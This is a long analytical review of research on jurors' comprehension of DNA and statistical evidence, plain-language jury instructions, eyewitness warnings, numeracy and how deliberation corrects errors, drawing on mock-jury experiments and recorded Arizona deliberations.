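The trial was probably too short to test note-taking fairly, because jurors answered the researchers' questions right after a video of little more than an hour and had little time to forget. Allowing jurors to ask questions may not have helped because jurors have to notice a misunderstanding before they can ask about it. Chance may also have played a part, since the jurors who could ask questions had less formal education than the others. Dann and colleagues think this explains why they did worse on one item.

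Study time may explain part of the gain from notebooks and checklists. The researchers offered jurors with these aids extra time to review them before the video ended, and a control group given the same time to think might also have improved. Notebooks may also help one side more than the other, even when they reprint both sides' slides. Jurors who had only notebooks and notes rated the defense case as weaker than did jurors who had notes alone or notes and questions. The groups did not rate the experts differently, though, and the researchers suspect that most of the gap came from an unexplained difference in how much jurors believed the bank teller.

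### What the jurors understood

Before deliberating, jurors answered an average of 5.6 out of 8 comprehension questions correctly, and afterwards 5.8. The percentages for particular statements show where they had trouble:

| Statement | Correct before deliberation | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| Mitochondria are inside the cell nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
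| Analysts compare about 600 base pairs (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A match means the same sequence in two samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| The match is irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| The match shows about a 1% chance that someone else did it (false) | 43% | 32% |

Jurors did well on the biology. The researchers had the defendant mention a half-brother who shared only his father, and neither the lawyers nor the experts explained that the half-brother's mitochondrial DNA would not match. After deliberation, 90% of jurors worked out that he could not be the source. When asked to define mitochondrial DNA evidence in their own words, only 2% mentioned heteroplasmy, the defense expert's main point, but 68% recognized its definition in a true-or-false question. The choice of test could therefore have changed how well jurors appeared to understand the evidence.

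Deliberation helped with facts that one juror could pass on to another, such as the number of base pairs. It did not help jurors reject the defense attorney's fallacy, which the defense lawyer had argued outright, and it made more jurors accept the prosecutor's fallacy, which nobody had argued. The eight-question scale leaves out the prosecutor's fallacy item. Including it would have reduced the average gain from deliberation from about 0.2 of a question to about 0.1.

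Some jurors who agreed that there was about a 1% chance that someone else was guilty may have started at even odds, in which case, as Dann and colleagues point out, the statement is about right. Others seem to have agreed with it without believing it. Among jurors who were still undecided before deliberating, 60% agreed with the statement, but the same group put the probability that the defendant was the robber at only 64% on average.

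These ambiguities affect which side appears to have benefited from jurors' mistakes. In the raw answers, 48% of jurors accepted the prosecutor's fallacy and just under 40% agreed that the match was irrelevant. Kaye and colleagues nevertheless concluded that errors favoring the defense were more common. Answers to another item support that conclusion, since more than half of the jurors who leaned toward acquittal, and 38% of those who leaned toward conviction, agreed that there was only a 1 in 57 chance that the defendant was guilty. That answer relies on the defense expert's count and ignores the other evidence.

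Jurors' overall estimates also suggest that they gave the match too little weight. Before deliberating, the median juror put the probability that the defendant was the robber at 80%. Even with the defense expert's figure of 10 in 5,072, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 507, so a juror who gave it full weight and ended at 80% would have started below 1%. That seems too low for a man with a scar like the robber's, a similar sweatshirt and a roll of cash he could not explain. Distrust of the laboratory, or the possibility that someone else had worn the sweatshirt, could explain some of the gap.

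At that point 48% of jurors favored conviction and 34% acquittal. After deliberation, 20 of the 60 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree.

### Education and attitudes to science

Education affected comprehension more than deliberation did. Jurors who had taken more science and math courses also scored higher, even compared with others at the same level of education.

Attitudes toward science are harder to interpret. Most of the jurors were enthusiastic about science, but 40% agreed that people depend on it too much and on faith too little, and 30% thought it changed life too fast. Older, nonwhite and less educated jurors were more likely to have such reservations. Jurors who feared contamination understood the DNA evidence less well. They may have stopped following testimony they had already decided not to trust, or they may have worried because they found it confusing. Education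 could also explain part of the connection, since it is related to both attitudes and test scores.

Before the trial, 64% of the jurors rated DNA evidence "extremely reliable", the top of the scale, while only 14% rated expert evidence in general that highly. Most, however, had heard little or nothing about mitochondrial DNA.

### A tutorial for jurors

A tutorial tries to teach jurors the subject before they need it. In *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*, Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010) built an 18-minute lesson that began with basic terms and worked up to how analysts produce a DNA profile and calculate a random match probability. An expert delivered it as part of her testimony in a 35-minute online mock murder trial, with or without animated graphics. The 470 mock jurors, all Australians eligible for jury duty, watched alone and did not deliberate. A control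 group heard no DNA expert and was told only that the DNA tests had been inconclusive.

Everyone answered the same 19 multiple-choice questions about DNA one to four weeks before the trial and again after it:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard the tutorial | 24% | 61% | 37 points |
| Heard no DNA expert | 22% | 38% | 16 points |

The control group improved without any teaching, presumably because its members had seen the questions before and perhaps looked some of them up. A fairer estimate of the tutorial's effect is therefore 21 points, the difference between the two groups' gains. The groups also differed by 21 points on a longer test that included ten new questions, where the tutorial group answered 63% correctly and the control group 42%.

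That is a substantial effect for an 18-minute tutorial, but the study can't show that a carefully ordered lesson works better than ordinary expert testimony, because nobody in it heard any. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* contrasts the "dramatic" gain with the limited success of notes, questions and deliberation in the Delaware experiment. But even the Delaware jurors without aids had heard two experts and seen their slides, and the jurors as a whole answered about 70% of the comprehension questions correctly before deliberating, so the aids had much less room to improve their understanding.

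Graphics added little to what jurors learned. Jurors who saw them gained an average of 6.8 correct answers out of 16 on DNA profiling, compared with 6.3 for those who only listened, a difference that could be due to chance. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson emphasize instead that graphics brought the conviction rate of the least-informed jurors closer to that of the best-informed. Among jurors who knew least after the trial, 75% convicted when the tutorial was purely spoken and about 55% when graphics accompanied all of it. But the researchers sorted jurors by how much they knew after the tutorial, so the groups they compared were no longer randomly assigned, and some were small.

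They also treat the lower conviction rate among well-informed jurors (55%, against 65% for the least informed) as a sign of better judgment, which is debatable. The match probability was 1 in 1 billion, so a well-informed juror should have had little doubt that the DNA on the victim's hands was the defendant's. The open question was whether his wife, who had visited the victim's apartment, could have carried it there, and knowing how a laboratory measures DNA doesn't answer that.

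Mock jurors were poor judges of their own learning. Those who found the tutorial easier to follow learned slightly less from it, and confidence in the verdict was unrelated to knowledge. If this is true of real jurors, the approval rates from Ohio and Tennessee are nearly useless as evidence of comprehension, and a court will learn little by asking jurors whether they understood an expert.

The tutorial taught jurors least about the random match probability, the topic that matters most for a verdict. The Australian Institute of Criminology reported learning gains of 18% on this topic, which got much less time in the lesson, and 52% on DNA profiling. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests how a tutorial could teach it better. Fewer than 1% of their German law students worked out the correct probability that the defendant was the source when given percentages, compared with 43% of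 those given frequencies and the expected numbers of true and false matches. Among professional judges, the share rose from 12.5% to 68%. A tutorial could work out those expected numbers in front of a jury, which would probably be a better use of the time than explaining the structure of a nucleotide.

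## Plain-language jury instructions

The Australian tutorial taught mock jurors some of the science, but jurors also have to learn the law from the judge's instructions, such as what the prosecution must prove and how sure jurors must be. Many American states have standardized texts, called pattern instructions, for judges to read aloud. An appeals court can overturn a verdict because the judge misstated the law, so judges tend to keep wording that higher courts have approved, even if jurors struggle to follow it.

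### Rewriting an instruction

Randall (2019), a linguist, quotes two lines about witnesses: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Both sentences turn verbs into nouns (nominalization), which hides the people who forget. The second also contains a double negative, and few jurors have ever used the word "misrecollection". Each problem has its own fix:

| Change | Result |
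| --- | --- |
| Remove the double negative | Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is common. |
| Turn the nouns back into verbs | People commonly fail to recollect things. They commonly misrecollect things innocently. |
| Use everyday words | People often forget things. They often make honest mistakes in what they remember. |
| Combine the sentences | People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember. |

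*Tackling Legalese* (2014) reports that California adopted the wording in the last line in 2003. This version drops "innocent", presumably because a mistake is by definition not a lie.

Instructions with embedded clauses are harder to follow. Severance and Loftus (1982), in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, quote a California instruction that jurors must "never speculate to be true any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness". A listener has to work out that someone asked a witness a question, that the question insinuated something, and that jurors should not assume it is true. The instruction doesn't identify who asked the question or make the order of events clear. Two short sentences could replace it: "A lawyer's question may suggest that something happened. Do not assume that it did."

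Some instructions are hard to understand because they are written to cover every case. Washington State's definition of "knowledge" used "or" five times, and Severance and Loftus calculated that spelling out each situation it covered would take 24 versions. Randall and Graf (2014) found that comprehension was worse for instructions with more passive verbs and more terms that jurors were presumed to know.

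Rewriting an instruction can also accidentally change its legal meaning. Washington's pattern instruction said that jurors were satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt if they had "an abiding belief" in the charge. Severance and Loftus's plainer version asked only whether they "believe in" it. Two legal experts reviewed the rewritten instructions, but a defense lawyer could still argue that the new wording lowers the standard of proof, because people can believe something without being settled in that belief. Such arguments sometimes succeed. In 1977 a Washington court found that a judge had committed reversible error by adding a single sentence about which doubts to disregard.

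Randall (2019) describes other kinds of resistance to California's project, which began in 1997. Some lawyers regarded the instructions as "sacred texts" that should inspire awe. Others said that the research on comprehension was wrong, or that jurors would not listen to clearer instructions.

### How much rewriting helps

The measured benefit of plain-language instructions depends on what researchers ask jurors to do. Robert and Veda Charrow (1979) read California's civil instructions aloud and asked people to paraphrase them. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions, and people paraphrased the key points substantially better. But the participants heard no trial and did not have to apply the law to any facts.

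Amiram Elwork, Bruce Sales and James Alfini (1977) tested Michigan's pattern instructions on negligence and a rewritten version that replaced "violated" with "broke" and "disregard" with "ignore". In one study, which included a whole trial, people who heard the pattern instructions understood the law no better than people who heard none. The rewritten instructions improved comprehension, but not people's ability to apply the law to the case. In later work with large samples of Midwestern jurors, the researchers concluded that the average juror may understand only half of a judge's instructions before deliberating.

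Severance and Loftus measured both abilities. They showed 216 students, all registered voters, a one-hour videotaped burglary trial in which the defendant admitted a previous conviction. The students then heard no instructions, Washington's pattern instructions or the rewritten ones. They answered multiple-choice questions about the law and judged whether proposed solutions to short, unrelated cases were legally correct:

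| Correct answers | No instructions | Pattern instructions | Rewritten instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 71% | 76% | 80% |
| Applying the law, overall | 56% | 61% | 68% |
| Applying the rule on intent | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| Applying the rule on reasonable doubt | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| Applying the rule on previous convictions | 55% | 63% | 69% |

The rewritten instructions led to better application of the law than the pattern instructions did, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference on the multiple-choice questions was not. On both measures, rewriting removed roughly a sixth of the errors that remained after the pattern instructions. The application scores are less impressive than they look, because agreeing or disagreeing at random would be right about half the time, and students who heard no instructions did little better than that.

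Multiple-choice questions leave less room for improvement because people can recognize a correct rule that they could not have stated, just as the Delaware jurors recognized a definition of heteroplasmy that few had mentioned. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* quotes a review that puts mock jurors' comprehension of standard instructions at 50% to 70% and attributes part of the variation to whether researchers used paraphrasing or multiple choice. Comprehension figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how researchers tested comprehension.

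The rewritten instructions also seemed to affect verdicts. Among students who deliberated, 14 of 36 voted guilty after hearing no instructions, 6 of 36 after the pattern instructions and 1 of 36 after the rewritten ones. This is some evidence that the plainer definition of reasonable doubt did not make conviction easier. But the students deliberated in groups of six, and all six guilty votes after the pattern instructions came from one group, so the difference between the two sets of instructions is mostly due to a single mock jury. Among students who did not deliberate, the numbers of guilty votes were almost the same, at 20, 19 and 17.

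A juror may also understand an instruction and not follow it. Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum (1973) gave mock jurors evidence of a defendant's previous convictions and told half of them to use it only for a limited purpose. The instruction had no effect on their decisions. Severance and Loftus got better answers about this rule after rewriting it, but they were asking what the law required, and a juror who knows the answer may still think that a man with a record probably did it. Plainer wording is unlikely to change that. In the price-fixing experiment, jurors set aside the tripling of damages when the judge explained why the law required it, which suggests that explaining the reason for a rule may help more than simplifying its wording.

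### Questions from the jury room

Severance and Loftus also studied what confuses real jurors by asking judges in King County, Washington, for the written questions that juries had sent them during deliberations over one year. Juries in 99 of 405 trials (24%) had sent at least one. Many of the questions in criminal trials were about the definition of the crime, and several were about the meaning of "intent". One jury reported that it was split 11 to 1 because one member needed a better definition, and the judge told the jurors to reread the instructions.

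That was the usual answer, although the Supreme Court had said in 1946 that a judge should clear up any difficulty a jury raised explicitly. Judges had reason to be cautious, since any new explanation could give the losing side grounds for appeal.

These jurors had a written copy of the instructions, so they were probably asking because they did not understand the text rather than because they had forgotten it. A written copy can help jurors remember the instructions, but its sentences are just as difficult. At the time, seven states barred giving jurors a written copy in criminal trials and twelve required it. One argument against written copies was that they would give better readers too much influence. Severance and Loftus knew of no direct evidence for this, and cited research suggesting that written instructions improve deliberations.

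The questions probably understate the confusion, because jurors in a Pennsylvania study thought that they understood proposed instructions better than they did.

### Errors about the law in real deliberations

Recordings of real jury deliberations in Arizona give more direct evidence. The state's supreme court allowed the taping on the understanding that only the researchers would see the tapes, and 95% of jurors agreed to take part (American Bar Foundation, 2007). Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2015) studied what jurors in 50 civil cases said about their instructions in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*.

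The jurors took the instructions seriously. The ABA Journal reports that somebody read an instruction aloud in 92% of the cases, and that 26 of the juries brought up the instructions within the first five minutes. Of the jurors' comments about the instructions, 16% contained a comprehension error. The judge or another juror corrected about half of these, leaving around 8% of comments with an uncorrected error.

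In Phoebe Ellsworth's 1989 study of mock juries, one fifth of jurors' statements about the law were seriously wrong, which is not far from Arizona's 16%. According to *Real Jurors' Understanding of the Law in Real Cases*, the jurors spent over 20% of their time on the law, and only about half of their statements about it were correct. Her results sound much worse than Arizona's, but much of the apparent contrast may come from the remaining 30% of statements, which were neither correct nor seriously mistaken. A less strict count might not treat these as errors.

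Ellsworth's findings on correction are more discouraging. Some jurors corrected others, but jurors abandoned an equal number of correct statements for mistaken ones, so deliberation brought little net progress. The same could be true of the Arizona juries, because their correction rate counts the errors jurors fixed but not the correct views they gave up. The rate also covers only what jurors said aloud, and a juror with a mistaken idea of negligence may vote on it without mentioning it.

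### Teaching jurors to weigh evidence

Judges sometimes use instructions to explain how reliable a kind of evidence is. Such an instruction can make jurors more skeptical of all evidence of that kind, or more sensitive to how strong the evidence is. Either effect could reduce convictions on weak evidence, so researchers can tell them apart only if they also test the instruction with strong evidence.

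In 2012 New Jersey's courts released a detailed instruction on eyewitness identification. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording and lists factors for jurors to consider, such as stress, distance, lighting and how the police ran the lineup. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people recruited online, who watched a murder trial of about 35 minutes that depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version of the identification, the officer running the photo lineup did not know which man was the suspect, and the lineup had eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew, and the lineup had five. The judge read either New Jersey's instruction or a short one modeled on Florida's.

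Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, tested a different approach with 411 British adults. She thought judges' warnings fail because they state conclusions without explaining them, and because jurors usually hear them after starting to form a story of what happened. Her "training" direction described research on false memories and gave examples. Participants read it before the evidence. The case was a killing during a fight between groups of youths. In the strong version, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the attack straight away. In the weak version, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first.

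The table compares these experiments with two that Papailiou and colleagues describe. One tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a general caution about eyewitnesses that American courts adopted in the 1970s. The other tested a set of 24 slides on what makes an identification reliable.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Guilty, strong identification | Guilty, weak identification | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
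| Greene | No *Telfaire* instruction | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Greene | *Telfaire* instruction | 7% | 3% | 4 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Florida-style instruction | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides | 55% | 16% | 39 points |
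| Helm | No direction | 72% | 41% | 31 points |
| Helm | Training direction | 73% | 24% | 50 points |

New Jersey's instruction cut convictions by 14 percentage points whether the identification was strong or weak, so there is no sign that it helped jurors tell good identifications from bad ones, which was its purpose. It may still be an improvement. Suppose 100 trials rest on each kind of identification. The instruction would then prevent 28 convictions. If it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffers, preventing those convictions is worthwhile as long as at least three of the 28 defendants are innocent.

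Helm's direction seems to have done so, though her evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The direction widened the gap, but not by a statistically significant amount, since chance alone would produce a widening that large about one time in ten. Her participants also had an easier task. Even without a direction, they convicted far less often on the weak evidence than on the strong, while Papailiou and colleagues' participants hardly noticed the difference between a good lineup and a bad one. Helm's direction also explained the specific problem in her weak case, that information a witness picks up after a crime can alter their memory of it. It might help jurors less when the problem is that the witness saw the robber from too far away.

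Timing alone cannot explain Helm's result, because other participants heard a brief, conventional warning, also before the evidence, and it did not significantly change their verdicts. The explanations and examples in the training direction therefore seem to matter. The direction might have worked less well after the evidence, but Helm did not test this.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may take a long warning from the judge as a hint that this witness is unreliable. New Jersey's instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the other instruction, in a trial that lasted little more than half an hour. The researchers showed the slides before the trial materials, so participants had no reason to see them as a comment on the witness. Researchers could test this explanation by having someone other than the judge deliver New Jersey's text. Similarly, opposing experts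 made jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment warier of good and bad research alike.

Papailiou and colleagues also propose that judges leave out the lineup warnings when the police followed good procedure. In their experiment, reading the New Jersey instruction only in the weak case would have produced conviction rates of 26% in the strong case and 9% in the weak one, a gap of 17 points. The judge, rather than the jury, would then have to distinguish strong identifications from weak ones, and Helm cites American research suggesting that judges' beliefs about memory can also differ from experts'.

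## Numeracy, and what deliberation corrects

Notebooks, tutorials and plainer instructions give every juror the same help, but jurors differ in how well they can use numbers. Peters, in *Numeracy and risk perception*, defines this skill, called numeracy, as the ability to understand and use basic probability and mathematical concepts. She cites an estimate that about half of Americans lack the math skills to use the numbers in a newspaper.

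Researchers usually measure numeracy with short arithmetic questions. Two from a scale that Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published in 2001 go roughly like this:

- If you roll a fair die 1,000 times, how many times would you expect an even number? (500)
- If 1 ticket in 1,000 wins a car, what percentage of tickets win? (0.1%)

A juror must be able to convert between frequencies and percentages to see that a "1 in 1,000" match and a "0.1%" match are equally strong. In 2001, Jonathan Koehler tested this skill by asking people how many residents of a city of 500,000 would match a DNA profile. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, 60.7% of those given the match statistic as a frequency answered correctly, compared with 42.1% of those given a probability. This may help explain why a match is more persuasive when it is stated as a percentage. A juror who can't work out that 0.1% of 500,000 is 500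 people is unlikely to consider how many others could match.

Peters and colleagues showed in 2006 that wording affects less numerate people more. Their participants read a psychologist's assessment of Mr. Jones, a patient about to leave a mental health facility. Some read that 10 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence in the first several months, and others read that 10% would. Less numerate participants who read "10%" rated the risk at 2.5 on average, on a scale starting at 1. Less numerate participants who read "10 of every 100" and more numerate participants who read either version averaged between 3.7 and 3.9.

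Hans and others take this to mean that less numerate people do not see that the two figures are equal. But each person saw only one version and rated only the risk, so some may have known that 10% means 10 in 100 without picturing ten patients. The test statistic also implies that only 46 people took part, or about a dozen per group. *Reasons to do your maths homework* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that, in the same research, less numerate students rated a student's exam performance higher when told she had answered 74% of the questions correctly than when told she had answered 26% incorrectly.

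Another of Peters's experiments is closer to a trial because it combined a number with a story. She and her colleagues gave 58 highly educated people three simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack, with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. The less numerate readers' estimates barely changed with the stated probability and depended more on how convincing they found the narrative. If jurors behave the same way, the story model may describe less numerate jurors better than numerate ones.

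There is less direct evidence about forensic testimony. In the mitochondrial DNA experiment, jurors who had taken more math and science courses understood the evidence better, but coursework is only a rough proxy for numeracy. Rogers and Vanderplas also cite a 2018 fingerprint experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues, in which jurors rated the defendant about equally likely to be the source whether the likelihood ratio was 10 or 100,000. A few numerate jurors may have responded to the ratio without changing the average much.

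### Why better math is not enough

Helm, Hans and Reyna argue in *Trial by Numbers* (2017) that most errors with match statistics come from confusion about overlapping groups rather than weak arithmetic. In their medical example, 10% of people have a disease, and a test gives the right result for 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who do not. Of every 100 people, 8 of the 10 sick ones test positive and so do 18 of the 90 healthy ones. A person with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 26 chance of being sick, or 31%. Most people, including medical experts, say the chance is closer to 70%. They can do the division, but they overlook the 18 healthy people who test positive.

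Their remedy is a two-by-two table that keeps the groups apart. One of their tables covers a person who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the source before the DNA test, with a random match probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplied by ten so that it counts people, it looks like this:

| | Would match | Would not match | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left the sample | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Did not leave the sample | 1 | 998 | 999 |
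| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

Two people would match and one of them left the sample, so a matching person has a 50% chance of being the source. In a second table, other evidence already makes the suspect 90% likely to be the source, and the same match raises that to 99.99%.

Helm and colleagues present the first table as the result of searching a database of 1,000 people that may be known to include the culprit. The 50% is right if nobody has tested the other 999, but a search tests everyone. If the culprit is certain to be in the database and certain to match, and the search finds only one match, that person must be the culprit. Helm and colleagues specialize in this subject and still applied a correct table to the wrong case, which somewhat supports their view that skill with numbers is not enough.

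Evidence on whether the tables would work in court is mixed. Like the tables, Nance and Morris's chart did the arithmetic for jurors, but it did not help. Lindsey and colleagues got large gains from giving people expected numbers of true and false matches, and a two-by-two table is closer to their method. Its weak point is the "Total" column, which, like the updated-odds format, needs a starting probability that only the jury can supply.

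Helm and colleagues also oppose "blue-ribbon" juries, whose members courts choose for their education or training. England and the United States used such juries for many years but gradually abandoned them in favor of juries that represent the community. Numerate jurors should be better at calculations such as lost profits, but in one personal injury case the more numerate mock jurors found it harder to put a figure on pain and suffering.

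### Skilled reasoners and contested science

Another objection to choosing numerate jurors is that they may be better at defending what they already believe. In 2012 Dan Kahan, Peters and others reported that Americans with higher scores on science literacy and numeracy were more divided along cultural lines over how dangerous climate change was. Hans describes these people as more biased, but the survey measured opinions, and an association between skill and polarization does not show that skill causes polarization.

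Kahan, Peters and colleagues then tested the idea more directly in an experiment they first circulated in 2013. Participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of the first group improved and 84% of the second. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 would think it worked. Other participants saw the same numbers as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people did better on the skin cream. On guns, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans were further apart than the least numerate ones.

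This second finding has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for a link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample drawn to represent the American public and found none. Motivated reasoning itself is much better established, but there isn't good reason to expect jurors who are good at math to do more of it. The parties in the Hardeman trial apparently cared more about skill than attitude, since the questionnaire asked prospective jurors about training in statistics, epidemiology and toxicology but not about trust in science.

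### How a jury might correct its members

A jury needs only one numerate member if that person can teach the others. Suppose all twelve jurors start at odds of 1 to 100 that the defendant left a trace, and an expert reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000. One juror understands the LR and moves to odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The other eleven treat the LR as if it were 10 and move to odds of 1 to 10, or 9%.

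If the correct member persuades the rest, the jury ends at 91%. Psychologists call this "truth wins". Research on groups, much of it by Patrick Laughlin, suggests that it happens when a person with the right answer can demonstrate it to those who got it wrong, as with a simple algebra problem. Even then, the correct member often needs a second person's support.

If the majority wins, the jury ends at 9%, and the juror who understood the likelihood ratio either gives in or holds out. In an article on the film *12 Angry Men*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that a single juror is highly unlikely to win over eleven others, as Henry Fonda's character does in the film.

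Group polarization could even push the jury's estimate below 9%. Eleven jurors think the match is weak, so the jury mostly hears reasons to think so, and each juror may become more confident that it is. The jury would then do worse than its average member.

Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer showed in 1996 that groups can be more or less biased than individuals, depending on how common the bias is and how the group combines its members' views. Majority rule alone can have either effect. If 30% of people make a mistake, only about 4% of randomly chosen juries of twelve will have a majority who make it. If 70% make it, about 88% of juries will. Majority rule therefore makes juries less prone than individuals to rare mistakes but more prone to common ones, such as underweighting a match.

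"Truth wins" also depends on having a knowledgeable juror in the room. If 1 person in 12 understands an LR, many juries will have nobody who does, especially small ones:

| Jury size | At least one juror understands the LR | At least two do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 65% | 26% |
| 8 | 50% | 14% |
| 6 | 41% | 8% |

Juries of six are common in state civil cases, and federal civil juries most often have eight members. It may also be optimistic to expect one juror in twelve to understand the statistics. In the 2025 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, only 3% of the participants who heard an explanation of likelihood ratios updated correctly, after excluding those who started at even odds. At that rate, 31% of twelve-person juries would include at least one such person. Lawyers may lower the chance further by using jury selection to remove people who know something about the subject.

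In a criminal trial, a knowledgeable juror's influence also depends on which side the juror is on. *A Jury of One* cites mock jury research in which minorities arguing for acquittal persuaded other jurors more easily than minorities arguing for conviction. A juror who explains that a match means less than the others think would therefore persuade them more easily than one who explains that it means more.

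### Facts and law in Ellsworth's mock juries

Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better than One?*, recorded 18 mock juries during their first hour of deliberation. The 216 adults had watched a two-and-a-half-hour videotape of a murder trial, in which the defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defense. (She had to discard a nineteenth jury because an amateur actor who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men* dominated it with arguments from the play.) Another 72 people watched the trial but did not deliberate. Everyone then took a test on the facts and a test on the judge's instructions:

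| Test | Jurors' average score | Expected from guessing | Compared with people who did not deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, with four possible answers | 8.8 of 14 | 3.5 | Better |
| Law, true or false | 11.7 of 18 | 9 | No different |

The 216 people averaged 11.7 on the law, which is very unlikely to happen by guessing. Ellsworth describes the score as no different from guessing, which is fair for a single juror, because someone who guessed would get 12 or more right about one time in eight. Assuming jurors guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about half of the facts and 30% of the law. The last column has the stronger evidence about deliberation, since an hour of discussion improved jurors' grasp of the facts but not of the law.

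The recordings suggest why. After an hour, none of the juries still had an important fact wrong. For example, the coroner had found the victim's razor folded in his back pocket, which made it hard to believe that he had attacked the defendant with it. Some jurors suggested that he or a policeman had put it away after the stabbing, but the juries eventually rejected these ideas. The jurors had all watched the same tape, and those who remembered something correctly usually defended it.

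Jurors didn't defend their correct views of the law in the same way. They seemed unsure of the rules, and the most forceful version usually prevailed. Jurors brought up involuntary manslaughter 93 times, although the judge had said it did not apply, and 51 of these remarks were clearly wrong. On two juries, people who had voted not guilty switched to manslaughter because others convinced them that self-defense was the same as involuntary manslaughter, and nobody in the room could correct the mistake.

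A jury can only learn from its best member if it can tell who that is. Ellsworth's juries were poor at this when they chose a foreperson. Sixteen of the 18 picked a man, although 65% of the jurors were women, and they usually chose a man who said he had experience. The forepersons were hardly more likely than the other jurors to have served on a jury before (39% against 36%). But the jurors may have taken little care over the choice because they did not yet know how much they disagreed, and a foreperson need not be the person others believe about the evidence.

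How a jury starts may also matter. Half of the juries voted first, and the other half began by discussing the evidence. Those that began with the evidence talked more and brought out more facts, which should give a juror who understands a statistic a better chance to explain it before others commit themselves. But the juries chose how to start, so the more talkative ones may have preferred to discuss first.

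Ellsworth warned that the case in her study was a simple homicide of a kind familiar from television, and that she could not tell how the juries would have handled unfamiliar technical evidence.

### Expert evidence in the Arizona recordings

The recordings of 50 civil juries in Arizona show juries handling technical evidence in real trials. In Shari Diamond's account, which Hans quotes, jurors considered experts' credentials but mostly tried to work out whether their testimony was accurate. Jurors who seemed to understand the evidence better helped the others and tended to be the most influential. Diamond concludes that juries draw on their most competent member to assess the evidence.

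This is the best support for "truth wins" from real trials, but it rests on the researchers' judgment of who understood the evidence. Jurors who speak often and fluently about the evidence will seem to have mastered it, and they are also influential. Nobody tested the jurors, and a civil trial provides no correct answers to check their understanding against. Jurors or judges also corrected only about half of the legal errors on the same recordings, which is another reason for caution.

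Still, the Arizona juries may really have been better than Ellsworth's at finding the right person to trust. Jurors can ask a nurse to explain a medical record or an accountant to explain a balance sheet, and they have good reason to believe the answer. Few juries include anyone with a comparable claim to know what "negligence" means. In Diamond and Casper's mock trials, forepersons likewise had extra influence only if they said they had taken a statistics course. A qualification is a better guide than confidence, but it can also mislead, as when a nurse explains a subject outside her work.

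### Statistical reasoning before and after deliberation

The mitochondrial DNA experiment tested jurors before and after they deliberated in groups of eight, so we can compare its results with each model's predictions. Deliberation helped jurors with less formal education the most, but it did not help with the two fallacies.

Before deliberating, 43% of jurors correctly rejected the prosecutor's fallacy. If jurors were spread randomly, 99% of juries had at least one such juror. Nearly everyone should therefore have rejected it afterwards if one correct juror were enough to persuade the rest. If each juror had adopted the majority's view, with tied juries splitting evenly, about 35% would have rejected it, and 32% did. For the defense attorney's fallacy, following the majority would have left the initial 51% almost unchanged, and it did not change.

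The match is suggestive, but majority rule does not explain every result. Before deliberating, 70% of jurors knew that mitochondria are not inside the cell nucleus. Majority rule should have raised that share to about 87%, but it fell to 67%. Perhaps the juries never discussed the question, since it made no difference to the verdict. For the same reason, we can't be sure that they discussed the prosecutor's fallacy in the form that the questionnaire used.

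Verdicts in Schumann and Thompson's videotaped murder trial look more like group polarization, since the unanswered prosecutor's fallacy raised convictions only after jurors deliberated. A lawyer's fallacious argument may work mainly by giving jurors an argument to use in deliberation. Jurors can repeat it in one sentence, but refuting it requires explaining how many other people would match and what else connects the defendant to the crime.

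Deliberation therefore seems to correct errors in statistical reasoning less well than errors about the facts, much as it does with errors about the law. A juror can remind the others of a number, but explaining what it means is harder because they may not recognize that she is right. A table of expected matches could help by giving her something to point to.

### Diverse juries

Some researchers hope to improve deliberation by changing who takes part. In *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations* (2017), Bergold compared mock juries that included racial minorities with juries that did not. Both white and minority jurors made more high-quality contributions in the diverse juries. In a second study, she assigned participants to groups with different amounts of power and wealth, and mixed juries again produced better contributions. Hans cites a 2022 article of the same title, by Bergold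 and Margaret Bull Kovera, as evidence for the value of diverse juries.

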